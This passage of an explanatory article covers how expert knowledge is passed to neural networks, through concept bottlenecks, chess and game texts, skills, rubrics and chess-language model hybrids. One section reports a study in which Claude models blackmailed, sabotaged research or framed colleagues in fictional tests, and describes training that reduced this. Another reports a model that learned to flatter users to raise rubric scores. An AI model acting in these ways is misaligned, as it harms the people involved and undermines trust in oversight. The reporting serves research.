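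Concept bottlenecks can also leak badly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested for this by shuffling the concept labels among the images and retraining. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a network that still predicts the right answers must be passing information through the bottleneck that the concept labels don't describe. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while a well-known bottleneck with machine-proposed concepts leaked strongly through its continuous scores. The names of that network's concepts are weak evidence of how it reaches its answers, even though they may look like an expert's reasoning.

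### Telling a network what to ignore

Koh and colleagues also tested what happens when a network relies on the background of a photograph to identify a bird. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then changed the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7 percent of the birds wrong and the bottleneck network 48.2 percent. The named concepts helped because birds with the same wing color appeared on many backgrounds. They still didn't solve the problem, which a birdwatcher could have done by saying that the background doesn't matter.

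In 2017, Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed a way to train on that kind of correction. For each training example, an expert marks the irrelevant parts of the input, and the loss gains a penalty:

*λ* Σ_d (*A*_d × ∂/∂*x*_d Σ_k log *p*_k)²

Here *x*_d is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, and *A*_d is 1 if the expert marked it and 0 if not. The network gives answer *k* the probability *p*_k, so the derivative measures how strongly a small change in that pixel would affect the answers. A derivative of 0.3 adds 0.09*λ* to the penalty at a marked pixel and nothing at an unmarked one. NeuroChess also used derivatives, but it took their target values from a second network, whereas this method sets the target to zero wherever the expert has marked the input.

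Ross and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with a gray square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network relied on the square and did much worse in the test, but marking the corners as irrelevant during training prevented most of that drop. For cases where nobody has marked the irrelevant parts, they suggest training a series of networks, penalizing each new one for using the same parts of the input as those before it, and letting an expert choose among them.

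Later versions let the expert correct the network during training. The expert sees which parts of an image influenced the network's answer, marks the ones that shouldn't have, and resumes training. In 2020, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues applied this method to images of sugar beet leaves. Their network had learned to recognize diseased plants partly from the material around the leaf, which a plant scientist could immediately recognize as a mistake.

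This method requires little from the expert, who doesn't have to explain what a diseased leaf looks like. But a slope of zero only means that tiny changes to a marked pixel have no effect, and a larger change still might. The expert also has to be able to express the objection by marking part of the input. An expert can mark the background of a photograph, but if a network infers a patient's age from the whole x-ray and relies on that, there is no specific region to mark.

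### Tying a term to the data

The other methods run into the same difficulty, because someone has to connect the expert's terms to data the network receives. KBANN could use the biologists' rules because the rules referred to letters at numbered positions in the DNA. NeuroChess needed Berliner's features, and a concept bottleneck needs examples labeled for whether each concept is present.

Banaee and Lowry (2025), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, show how much this can filter out, although they didn't train a network. They described chess strategies as regions in a space of measurable quantities, such as mobility, pressure and control of the center. They collected candidate strategies from books, annotated games and websites, and kept only those that develop over several moves and that a program could measure from the position. They chose three of these for their demonstration: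 attacking the king, sacrificing material for a lasting advantage, and dominating space. They set each region's boundaries by hand and compared the results with expert comments on individual games.

Labels are less restrictive than definitions because an expert can label a concept she can't define. Some of her tacit knowledge can then reach the network through her judgments, much as trainee chick sexers learned from an expert who checked their answers. This requires a great many judgments. The x-ray study used ten ratings for each of its 36,369 images, or more than 360,000 ratings, and chess and medical textbooks don't come with such a set of judgments.

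## Can a network learn a skill from what experts have written?

Experts rarely label thousands of examples, but they have written plenty of textbooks, game manuals, forum comments and work instructions. A network that could learn directly from these would save the work of turning them into rules or labels. Researchers have used such text as judgments of particular moves, as advice during a game, as training data for a language model, as instructions in its prompt, and as a checklist for grading its answers. To find out whether the text helped, they need to compare the learner with one that had no text. Ideally, a third learner gets the same amount of irrelevant text, because extra words, or the components added to read them, can change the results regardless of what the words mean.

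### Verdicts on chess moves

People who comment on chess moves often say whether the move was good. For *SentiMATE*, Kamlish, Bentata Chocron and McCarthy (2019) collected hundreds of thousands of commented moves from chess websites and kept about 15,000 whose comments judged the move. They labeled 2,090 comments by hand as approving or disapproving, then trained a language network to classify the rest. It classified 91.4 percent of 233 new comments correctly. A second network then learned to predict whether the comment on a move was approving, using only the board before and after the move.

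The 91.4 percent measures only how well the first network read comments, so Kamlish and colleagues tested the second network by having it play chess. It won 81 of 100 games against a program that moves at random. Because the network had trouble delivering checkmate, they stopped each game after 40 moves and gave the win to whichever side Stockfish rated as ahead. The network also beat DeepChess, an earlier neural network program, once as White and once as Black, though DeepChess could look only one move ahead. Neither program's play has any randomness, so further games would have repeated these two.

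The network evidently learned something from the comments, but most human beginners could also beat a player that moves at random. It trained on only 15,000 moves, while DeepChess had learned from over a million moves labeled with game results, so comments might be an efficient source of knowledge, but two games are far too few to show this. A better comparison would have trained the same network on the same 15,000 moves, using game results as the labels.

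The method also discards most of what a commentator writes. It reduces "This wins a pawn because the knight is pinned" to "good," so the second network has to infer the reason. That network learned, for example, to keep its queen on e4, in the middle of the board. Kamlish and colleagues count this as a strength, but Thrun saw a similar habit in NeuroChess and traced it to a misleading correlation in grandmaster games.

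Textbooks are harder to use than comments because one sentence may discuss several moves. For *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)* (2023), Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro took 1,164 sentences from Edward Lasker's *Chess Strategy* and labeled those about a move as positive, negative, neutral or uncertain. They trained standard language networks to predict the labels. The best scored 68 percent on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Replacing the names of moves and players with placeholders changed the scores little, so the networks were apparently relying on the tone of the sentences and making little use of the chess content.

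The two researchers blame part of the difficulty on the missing board diagrams. Lasker writes, for instance, that Black seems to have enough protection "with his Knight and Bishop," and a reader needs the diagram to know which move he means. Even the people labeling the sentences found some hard to interpret without the diagrams.

A follow-up, *Aspect-based Sentiment Evaluation of Chess Moves (ASSESS)* (2024), had a network judge each move separately, grouped with its player and verb, as in "Black – play – e5." The network's best F1 score was 62 percent, but 437 of the 723 labels were positive, so a network that always answered "positive" would be right 60 percent of the time. Training on more balanced data made it better at detecting negative and neutral verdicts but lowered the overall score to 55 percent. Its verdicts agreed only loosely with Stockfish's evaluations. Neither textbook study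 had a program play chess, so they can't show that the textbook improved a program's moves.

### Manuals for game players

A program can also consult a text while it plays. In the classic experiment, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014, *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*) gave a program the official manual for *Civilization II*, a strategy game in which players found cities, develop technology and fight wars. One of the manual's 2,083 sentences advises building cities on plains or grassland with a river running through them.

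Before each step of the game, the program simulated 500 possible continuations, each 20 steps long. A neural network helped choose the actions. It predicted which sentence of the manual was most relevant and which of that sentence's words described an action or the situation, then used these predictions to estimate how good an action would be. The network started every game with all its weights at zero and learned only from the scores in the simulated games, without any labels for what the sentences meant. If reading "river" as a description of the terrain led to better cities, training strengthened that reading.

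The program played against the game's built-in computer player. Branavan and colleagues ran 200 games with each version of the program and counted a win only if it conquered the whole map within 100 steps.

| Version | Games won |
|---|---|
| Simple formula, no manual | 17.3% |
| Neural network, no manual | 26.1% |
| Neural network, manual with its words shuffled | 40.3% |
| Neural network, real manual | 53.7% |

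The shuffled manual, a control for irrelevant text, contained the same words equally often but in random order, so its sentences made no sense. About half of the apparent gain from the manual, 14.2 of 27.6 points, also appeared with the shuffled version. The network that reads text is larger, which by itself seems to have helped. The other 13.4 points appeared only when the words were in their proper order.

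In full-length games, the program won 65.4 percent with the manual and 31.5 percent without it, though these games had no shuffled control. Branavan and colleagues also found that a program given the manual for only the first 50 steps did just as well (53.3 percent) as one that kept it for all 100. The manual was written for beginners and mostly covers the opening phase, so the program had little to gain from it later.

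Later programs could start with more knowledge of language. In *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023), a language model read the manuals of Atari video games and identified which game events were good or bad. A separate learner then received extra rewards for the good ones and learned faster.

The language model can also play the game itself. *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 read the research paper that introduced Crafter, a survival game in which players gather food and make tools. GPT-4's training data ended before the game came out, so it can't have known the game already. Players are scored mainly on how many of 22 different achievements they reach in a game, with an adjustment for changes in health.

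| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 without the paper | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 with only a description of the actions | 8.2 |
| GPT-4 with the paper | 12.3 |
| Best trained program, after a million steps of practice | 11.7 |
| Human experts | 14.3 |

Most of the gain came from learning what the actions do, which is closer to knowing the rules than to expertise. The paper added another four points. GPT-4 followed it rather literally. Placing a stone is an easy achievement that a random player can get by chance, but GPT-4 never did it because the paper didn't describe it as useful.

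GPT-4 needed more than the text. At every step, it also had to answer nine questions that Wu and colleagues had written, such as whether the requirements for each action were met. With the paper but without the questions, it scored only 2.4, so some of the human knowledge in this system was in the questions.

Small models gained less in absolute terms. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on text versions of 23 Atari games. A summary of the manual or a sample of competent play more than doubled their scores on average. But their scores had been so low that they still reached less than a tenth of human performance in over 90 percent of the scenarios.

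### Books and reasons as training data

Unlike putting text in a prompt, training a model on it can permanently change the model's weights. An early attempt in chess was ChessGPT, a language model of about 3 billion weights that Xidong Feng and colleagues presented in 2023. They trained it on game records, annotated games, chess books and online discussions. It became better than general language models at following a game, judging positions and choosing moves. But the general models had received neither the extra games nor the extra text, and a chess model can learn a great deal from game records alone, so the comparison can't show how much the books contributed.

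A recent experiment, on behavior rather than chess, comes closer to isolating the value of an explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older versions of Claude, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. In fictional test scenarios, the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of cases.

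The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. They then produced new examples in which the assistant also resisted but was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3 percent. The assistant resisted in both sets, so the explanations probably account for much of the difference. The sets may also have differed in other ways, since the researchers gave the model extra instructions when it wrote the second set.

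The team also trained a model on conversations in which a *user* had the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These resembled the tests much less, yet 3 million tokens of them (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples. This model also behaved better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice was essential. As the last step in preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of bad behavior was 19 percent.

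Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one test, although few if any of the stories were about blackmail. They found that models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from question-and-answer chats with the same information.

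This is fairly strong evidence that written principles can change what a network does in new situations, but weaker evidence that an expert can teach a network a new skill this way. People wrote the constitution, but a language model wrote the training texts based on it. The network had also already been trained on a huge amount of text about ethics, which surely included the information that blackmail is wrong. The explanations may have taught it to apply what it had already learned, which is easier than learning to judge an outpost from scratch.

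### Instructions in the prompt

Many companies now give language models written instructions for specialized work. A common format is the "skill," a folder containing instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or examples. The model can open the folder when a task requires it.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these folders help on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Contributors supplied the skills from public collections or their own professional experience. The skills had to apply to a class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a specific task. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, the average success rate rose from 33.9 percent without skills to 50.5 percent with them.

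The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6). This makes sense if language models were trained on a lot of text about programming and less about topics such as processing signals from scientific instruments. On one task, detecting intrusions in a computer network, success rose from zero to 81.5 percent.

All three model combinations tested scored 8 to 12 points lower with instructions the models had written for themselves than with no instructions. Sometimes the model never opened its instructions, or writing them had used up effort it needed for the task. Sometimes the instructions were confidently wrong. The size of the loss may not mean much, because it was only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of such skills. The benefit of human-selected skills was almost the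 same in both versions, at 16.2 and 16.6 points.

Skills of ordinary length added 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive documents added only 0.7. The long and short documents were used on different tasks, so length may not be the whole reason. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the skills lowered the success rate. In the cases that the team examined, the instructions often prescribed a heavy procedure where a simpler one would have worked. An experienced colleague would know when to ignore such a procedure, but the documents didn't include that knowledge.

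The *SkillsBench* results have two further limits as evidence that models can learn from words. *SkillsBench* acknowledges that the experiment had no control with irrelevant text of equal length. Also, the features shared by the most helpful skills included ready-made scripts, which a model can run without learning anything from them.

This test was also easier than real use because the folder held only skills meant for the task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the same benchmark more realistic by adding irrelevant skills or having the model search a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially, even when the right skill was still available. Human expertise also includes knowing which knowledge applies to a problem.

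### Experts' checklists as rewards

Experts who can't explain how to write a good answer may still be able to say what a good answer contains. In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians. Professionals in law and finance have since written similar checklists, usually called rubrics. Each criterion has a number of points, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets:

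score = points for the criteria met / total of all positive points

Suppose a patient writes about sudden chest pain, and a made-up rubric gives 10 points for advising an emergency call, gives 5 for asking when the pain began, and subtracts 8 for suggesting a wait until morning. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 15/15, or 1. An answer that advises an emergency call but also suggests waiting until morning, without asking when the pain began, scores (10 − 8)/15, or about 0.13.

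The score can also serve as a reward in training. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores each, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The network receives only the scores, so it never has to read the rubric the way it would read a textbook. The first Stockfish networks similarly received the old formula's knowledge as scores.

In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with rubrics that split the judgment of an answer into named parts. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, their best version scored up to 28 percent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a single overall grade for each answer. A language model wrote most of the training rubrics, using reference answers as a guide, and the physicians' criteria served mainly as the test. The result shows that splitting a judgment into parts can help a network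 learn, but it is less direct evidence about the value of rubrics written by experts.

A model can also learn to earn high scores without acquiring the skill. In 2025, Zenan Huang and colleagues trained a model using rubrics for open-ended writing and conversation. The model started opening its answers with praise for the user's question and adding praise for its own answers, so they had to write further criteria to penalize this. Their final model gained 5.2 points on a group of open-ended tests.

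The scoring method also allows other shortcuts. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a model may learn to mention everything. It could also recommend an emergency call to everyone with chest pain, even someone who has clearly pulled a muscle, if no criterion deducts points for false alarms. A physician who wrote the rubric would see at once that this is bad medicine, but may not have thought to rule it out. The experts who built rule-based programs had the same trouble with exceptions. Testing on new questions doesn't solve the problem if the new rubrics have the same gaps, so researchers should check a rise in the score against something else, such as physicians' judgments of whole answers.

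### Connecting the words to the task

The more successful learners could connect the experts' words to features of the task. The textbook networks had no board, so they couldn't connect "the Knight" to a piece. The *Civilization* program had both the words and the terrain. In addition, 135 of the labels in the game's data, such as unit names, appeared in the manual, which gave the program a small head start. When Branavan and colleagues removed this shared vocabulary, the program won 49.0 percent of its games, down from 53.7 percent, a difference that could be chance with 200 games per version. The learner evidently doesn't need to know all the words in advance if it can find out what they refer to by trying them.

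Telling a model the rules doesn't always help it much, though. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models solve puzzles by drawing a path across a grid that obeyed hidden rules, then told them the rules. Claude Opus 5's score, which measures how efficiently it solved the first levels compared with people who had to discover the rules, rose from 59.9 to 97.8. The score of a much smaller model, with 27 billion weights, rose only from 8.0 to 10.1. Compared with generic text of equal length, the rules raised the large model's score by 34.1 points and the small model's by 1.0. Ning and colleagues conclude that the small model has trouble carrying out the rules even when it has them. The *SPRING* experiment had a similar result. GPT-4 scored 12.3 when given the paper, while GPT-3.5 scored just 3.3 with the same paper.

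Practice can make up for some of this weakness, as Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *TextCraft*, a strategy game played entirely through text. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered nearly all questions about the state of the game correctly but finished last of 18 models, with 4 wins in 100 games. A stronger model wrote handbooks for it. Haiku lost all ten games against Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-ranked opponent, when its handbook was based only on the rules, but won 35 of 70 when the handbooks were based on its own practice games.

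The same writer produced both kinds of handbook under the same length limits. The first gave cautious advice, such as expanding "only when rich and secure," which left Haiku to judge when that was. The others told it to build six to eight workers, put up a barracks at about a set time, and base the army on one type of soldier. Haiku could follow this plan but couldn't adapt it, and it never beat Claude Opus 5, which adjusted to its opponents. A language model wrote these handbooks, so they don't test human expertise. But a chess teacher who says "use your outpost when the time is right" also leaves the student to judge the timing.

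Feedback also seems to matter for work instructions. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that automatically improves a skill over repeated rounds. On the benchmark of professional tasks, the success rate was 60.7 percent with its skills, 56.4 percent with human-selected skills, 45.5 percent with no skills and 42.9 percent with skills a model wrote for itself. An automated process can therefore also produce good instructions.

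Practice after reading isn't strictly necessary, because GPT-4 played Crafter well on its first attempt and the models in *SkillsBench* used their instructions immediately. But these models had already been trained on vast amounts of text and, in many cases, on similar tasks. A chess network that starts with random weights has had no such training. To learn from Lasker, it would need some way to connect his words to the board and then many games to learn when his advice works. None of these studies gave a chess program both.

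## Why can a language model state good advice and still play badly?

General-purpose language models have probably absorbed more chess writing than any grandmaster, and they can explain an outpost about as clearly as most teachers, but they play much worse than their explanations would suggest. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had the leading models of February 2026 play each other at chess, with 40 games per pair. Each model received the position and all earlier moves as text, without a list of legal moves, and lost the game if it gave four illegal moves in a row. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was rated 1,325, GPT-5.2 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 236. The scale puts the weakest model at zero, so these ratings only compare the models with each other. Stockfish's evaluations of the games were roughly even in the opening and moved away from even in the middle game. The openings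 may have been even because the models knew them from text, though any weaker player also needs time to fall behind.

Estimates of language models' chess ratings on human scales vary a lot. In August 2025, Chessdom relayed an estimate of 1,686 for OpenAI's o3, while *LLM CHESS* (2025) put the same model, set to low effort, at about 758. More recently, Bhaskar and colleagues estimated 2,201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 2,071 for GPT-5.6-Sol on the scale of the chess site Lichess. The median grandmaster has 2,730 there, so even Gemini-3.1-Pro would score less than 5 percent of the possible points against one.

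One likely reason is that a model can give general advice without a board. "Put your knight on an outpost" is good advice in many positions, so a model can learn the sentence from text alone. To act on it, the model has to know where the pieces are, notice the outpost, and judge whether it matters more than everything else in the position. Much of the research still concerns the first step. Ciancarini and Pareschi surveyed 84 recent lines of chess research, and 18 of the 28 on language models tested whether a model makes legal moves or keeps track of the board. Models also have trouble describing particular positions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that they had persistent weaknesses in all five areas tested by the ChessQA benchmark, from basic facts about the board to descriptions in words.

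### Recognizing a threat and judging it

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) tested two of these steps separately in Go. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures the group by filling the last one. A move that leaves an enemy group with only one liberty is an atari. A move is sente if the opponent has to answer it nearby or suffer a large loss. An atari is often sente, but sometimes the opponent does better to give up the stones and play elsewhere.

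The team used LoGos, a language model with 7 billion weights that recommends Go moves and explains them. They trained it further on the comments Tomlin and colleagues collected, and added labels for Go terms and win-probability estimates from KataGo, a strong Go program.

The first test used 1,000 pairs of positions that differ only in where one stone is placed. In the first position of each pair, move A is an atari and about as good as another move, B. In the second, the threatened group has an extra liberty, so A is no longer an atari and the opponent can ignore it. KataGo's average estimate of the chance of winning after A drops from 48.0 to 4.6 percent.

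The model labeled A correctly in both positions for only 14.6 percent of pairs. Moving the stone lowered the share of "atari" answers only from 72.7 percent to 59.6 percent. The model correctly labeled B as something other than an atari in both positions for 91.8 percent of pairs. It had apparently learned what the surroundings of an atari look like, but couldn't reliably tell whether a move left exactly one liberty, which a beginner who has just learned the rule can do by counting. Its accuracy on real ataris also fell with the size of the threatened group, from 69.8 percent for two stones to 58.0 percent for five or more.

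The second test used 500 positions in which move A is a real atari but move B is far better, because losing the stones would do the opponent little harm. Most of the model's estimates were close to 0 or 100 percent for both moves, so Chen and colleagues compared only cases where the estimate was above 50 percent for one move and below it for the other. The model rated B higher in 46.7 percent of these, about what guessing would give. It was much better at rejecting plainly bad moves.

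The model also tended to prefer moves it had labeled as ataris. In the pairs where A was no longer an atari, the model preferred A in 90.8 percent of the clear comparisons if it had wrongly called A an atari, and in 50.0 percent if it had not. Where A was an atari but not sente, the figures were 73.1 and 26.3 percent. Each percentage is based on roughly 20 to 65 cases. The label may not cause the preference, since a single misreading of the board could produce both. But the pattern resembles that of a beginner who has learned that ataris are threats and plays every one.

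Chen and colleagues tested only this model and didn't compare it with a version trained without the terms, so their results can't show whether learning the terms helped or harmed the model's play.

### Joining a language model to a chess network

Bhaskar and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving a language model access to the activations of a network that plays chess well. Their system, QUEEN, has two main parts. One is a Leela network with 240 million weights, which plays at a nearly superhuman level without search but doesn't produce text. The other is SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion weights and almost no chess training.

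The team connected the two at 16 points with cross-attention, which lets the language model draw on Leela's activations for each of the 64 squares. For each piece of text it processes, the language model computes a list of numbers *q* from its own activations *d*. The connection also computes two lists for each square *s* from Leela's activations: a key *k*ₛ, which is compared with *q*, and a value *v*ₛ, which holds what the square can contribute. In simplified form, the new activations are:

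*a*ₛ = e^(*q*·*k*ₛ) / Σₜ e^(*q*·*k*ₜ)  and  *d*′ = *d* + tanh(*g*) Σₛ *a*ₛ*v*ₛ

If the model is about to write about d5 and training has made *q* match the key for d5, then *a* is large for that square and most of the added information comes from it. *g* starts at zero, so the connection has no effect at first. Leela's early layers feed the language model's early layers, and Leela's later layers feed its later ones, so the language model has access to both simple features and Leela's conclusions.

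At first, the language model can't make sense of these activations. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore froze both networks and trained only the connections, using questions whose answers a program could generate and check. They also added new tokens for the 64 squares and the 12 kinds of piece (six for each side). The model's usual vocabulary splits the names of squares inconsistently, and it associates "knight" and "bishop" with things that have nothing to do with chess. The questions came in four stages:

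| Stage | Example | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Current moves | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| Future board | After the bishop goes to h4, which pieces are on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
| Future moves | After a pawn goes to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? | 96.07% |

The questions about the future gave the model a sequence of up to eight moves to follow. Each later stage also included some questions from earlier stages to prevent forgetting.

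These questions teach the model facts about the board, but not which move is best. To teach it to choose moves, the team had GPT-5.6-Sol write explanations of 15,000 positions for about $650. They kept the 8,602 explanations whose recommended move was legal and, according to Stockfish, lowered the chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points. From this stage on, they trained the language model's weights as well as the connections. After training on these explanations, the model was rated 1,782 and still recommended some illegal moves.

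The team then improved it in seven rounds. Each round began with about 400,000 positions from human games, puzzles and the model's own games against Stockfish, and went through these steps:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish rates all three as poor, its own choice replaces the worst.
2. The model explains each of the three positions that these moves lead to.
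3. If one of those explanations recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position. After five attempts, it gives up.
4. Otherwise, a second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the original position. Its instructions forbid it to add any chess analysis of its own.
5. The program compares the main line in the merged explanation with the one in the model's first attempt. It keeps the merged explanation for training only if Stockfish prefers its move at the first point where the two lines differ.

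To choose the best move in step 4, the program uses the rule that whatever is bad for the opponent is good for the player. If *E* is the evaluation of a position for the side to move, then

*E*(position) = max over moves *m* of [−*E*(position after *m*)]

For example, if the three new positions are worth −0.4, +0.3 and +1.1 to the opponent, the first move is best and the original position is worth +0.4 to the player. AlphaZero's network also learned from its own search, but QUEEN learns the reasons given for a move as well as the move.

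After seven rounds, QUEEN was rated 2,697, just below the median grandmaster. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives 2,987 for the Leela network by itself. QUEEN is thus about 290 points weaker than the network it draws on and would be expected to score about 16 percent against it.

The next table compares QUEEN with three general models. A move counts as a mistake if it lowers the chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more. The last column is a language model's grade, from 1 to 5, for how accurately each explanation uses chess concepts.

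| Model | Rating | Puzzles with a sound first move | Puzzles with a whole line free of mistakes | Use of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2,697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2,201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2,071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1,822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.94 |

Each rating comes from only 32 games, so it could easily be off by 100 points or more. That may be why QUEEN's rating fell from 2,539 to 2,434 in one round. But QUEEN's lead of almost 500 points over the best general model is too large to be luck.

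### Where QUEEN's strength comes from

Novaknown's headline credits the chess engine, which is partly right. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version without Leela that received the position as text, and it was rated 514. But they tested this version before the seven rounds, so the fair comparison is with 1,782, not 2,697. It also lost all 32 of its games, so we can conclude little from its rating except that it was very weak.

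The headline also leaves out a second version, which kept Leela but skipped the four stages of questions. It got the same rating of 514, and its first move was sound in only 1.3 percent of puzzles, compared with 9.7 percent for the version without Leela and 73.9 percent for the version with both Leela and the questions. All three learned from GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations, so the explanations alone weren't enough to teach this model to play. It also needed good information about the board and practice in using it. Larger models can do without a connection to a network like Leela, since GPT-5.6-Sol plays far better than this from text alone.

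Stockfish's part in the training is harder to separate. The team used it to filter the first explanations, detect mistakes, supply some of the moves, and select which merged explanations to keep. They also replaced the numerical evaluation in every merged explanation with Stockfish's. So a lot of chess judgment reached QUEEN through the choice of examples.

None of the reported comparisons includes a model trained on the same positions and moves without the written explanations, so we can't tell whether learning to explain moves made QUEEN better at choosing them.

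The team tested whether the first explanations had to come from a leading language model. In another version, a program wrote them from templates, using features from Stockfish's old hand-written formula. An explanation might say, for instance, that a knight move leaves a pawn undefended. This version started at 2,115 and reached 2,497 after three rounds, while the original started at 1,782 and reached 2,346. The terms that chess experts had supplied for the old formula were evidently good enough to start from. But a Stockfish search also chose the lines that these explanations discussed, so the result is probably not due to the features alone.

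QUEEN's explanations are less impressive than its play. GPT-5.6-Sol graded them, along with its own and those of a model that had learned from it, so small differences in the grades mean little. Still, QUEEN's 2.76 for its use of concepts is low, since even a 3 means that an explanation is generally correct but makes serious false claims about the patterns in the position. In one example the team published, QUEEN describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square," although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

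QUEEN therefore chooses better moves than the general models but uses chess terms less accurately, which is the reverse of the usual problem. This is because Stockfish checks the moves in every round of training, but nothing checks the terms, so a false statement about a fork or an outpost can survive the merging and become training data. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Even a correct explanation may have had little effect on which move the model chose. In 22.8 percent of puzzles, QUEEN's first move was sound but the line it gave to support the move contained a mistake, so it didn't need a correct line to choose a sound move. In the published example, QUEEN names its move before it discusses the alternatives. Because it writes from left to right, that discussion can't have led to the choice, although the reasons in it may still be good.

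Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN just copies Leela's move and then invents reasons for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8 percent of the time. This is fair evidence against copying, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons decide the move. A better test would change a reason partway through an explanation and see whether the move changes too. Such tests are rare. Of the 84 lines of research in Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey, six tested whether explanations were correct or useful, and five tested whether they matched the process behind the decision.

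### How much gets lost in a text report

In 2025, Jaechang Kim and colleagues used a simpler way to connect a chess engine to a language model. They used concept vectors from the engine to find which concepts mattered most for a given move, then gave the names of those concepts to a language model that wrote the commentary. This makes the commentary less likely to discuss king safety when the pawns matter more. But as Bhaskar and colleagues point out, the method comments on a move it is given and doesn't choose one.

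Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, measured how much a text report leaves out. They trained two versions of a language model with 14 billion weights that could consult a Leela network at any time. Both versions received a short text report of Leela's top moves, with their probabilities and evaluations. The second version, called LLAMIA, also received Leela's activations, which a small network converted into 32 units that the language model could process like words. The training was otherwise the same.

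| Task | Text report only | Text report and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a human player's move | 45% | 53% |
| Ranking puzzles by difficulty (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Ranking puzzles by popularity (correlation) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explaining a move (overlap with human comments, 0–100) | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Commenting on a whole game (language model's grade, 0–1) | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The improvement seems to come from the content of the activations. Shuffling them lowered LLAMIA's scores toward those of the text-only version. Activations from another network, which encodes the board but doesn't play, helped far less than Leela's. The gap also remained when the language model grew from 4 billion weights to 14 billion.

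Harini and colleagues call this gap "verbalization debt" and conclude that words are a bottleneck. Their results support the narrower claim that this particular report leaves out a lot. It lists the best moves and their values but omits king safety and pawn structure, for example. A strong player could have written a much more informative report in words, but the team didn't test one.

The commentary grades also call for some caution, because the same kind of grade served as the reward in training. A small test with people is more convincing. Twelve players with ratings of at least 1,700 compared commentary from the two versions and preferred LLAMIA's in 72.2 percent of 180 judgments. Its advantage was larger for insight than for accuracy. The text report apparently gave the language model most of what it needed to describe the position, but less of what it needed to explain why a move was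 strong.

These tasks don't measure playing strength, so LLAMIA can't show whether the activations would also improve play, as they seem to have done for QUEEN. But in both systems, a trained connection let a network that had learned mostly from text use the activations of one that had learned from chess positions.

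## How alike must the representations of teacher and learner be?

QUEEN's language model and its chess network had different designs and had learned from different data, yet a trained connection let one use what the other encoded. On the other hand, a language model can pass a fondness for cats to another model through nothing but lists of numbers, and this works well only if the two started out as the same model. These results seem to conflict because "similar representations" can mean at least four things:

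- The learner can express the distinctions that the lesson depends on. This is representational overlap.
- The two representations have a similar geometry, so inputs that are close together for the teacher are also close together for the learner. Measures of representational alignment usually test for this.
- There is a map from one representation to the other, and the learner can find it with the examples it has.
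- The two networks share an origin, meaning that they started from the same weights.

### An outpost in two numbers

A simplified outpost shows how these can come apart. Let *k* be 1 if a knight stands on an advanced square and 0 if not, and let *p* be 1 if an enemy pawn can attack that square. Leaving out the friendly pawn, the square is an outpost if *k* = 1 and *p* = 0. Suppose the teacher encodes *k* and *p* separately, and three learners encode the same squares in other ways:

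| *k* | *p* | Outpost? | Learner A: *k* − *p* | Learner B: *k* + *p* | Learner C: *k* + *p* and *k* − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
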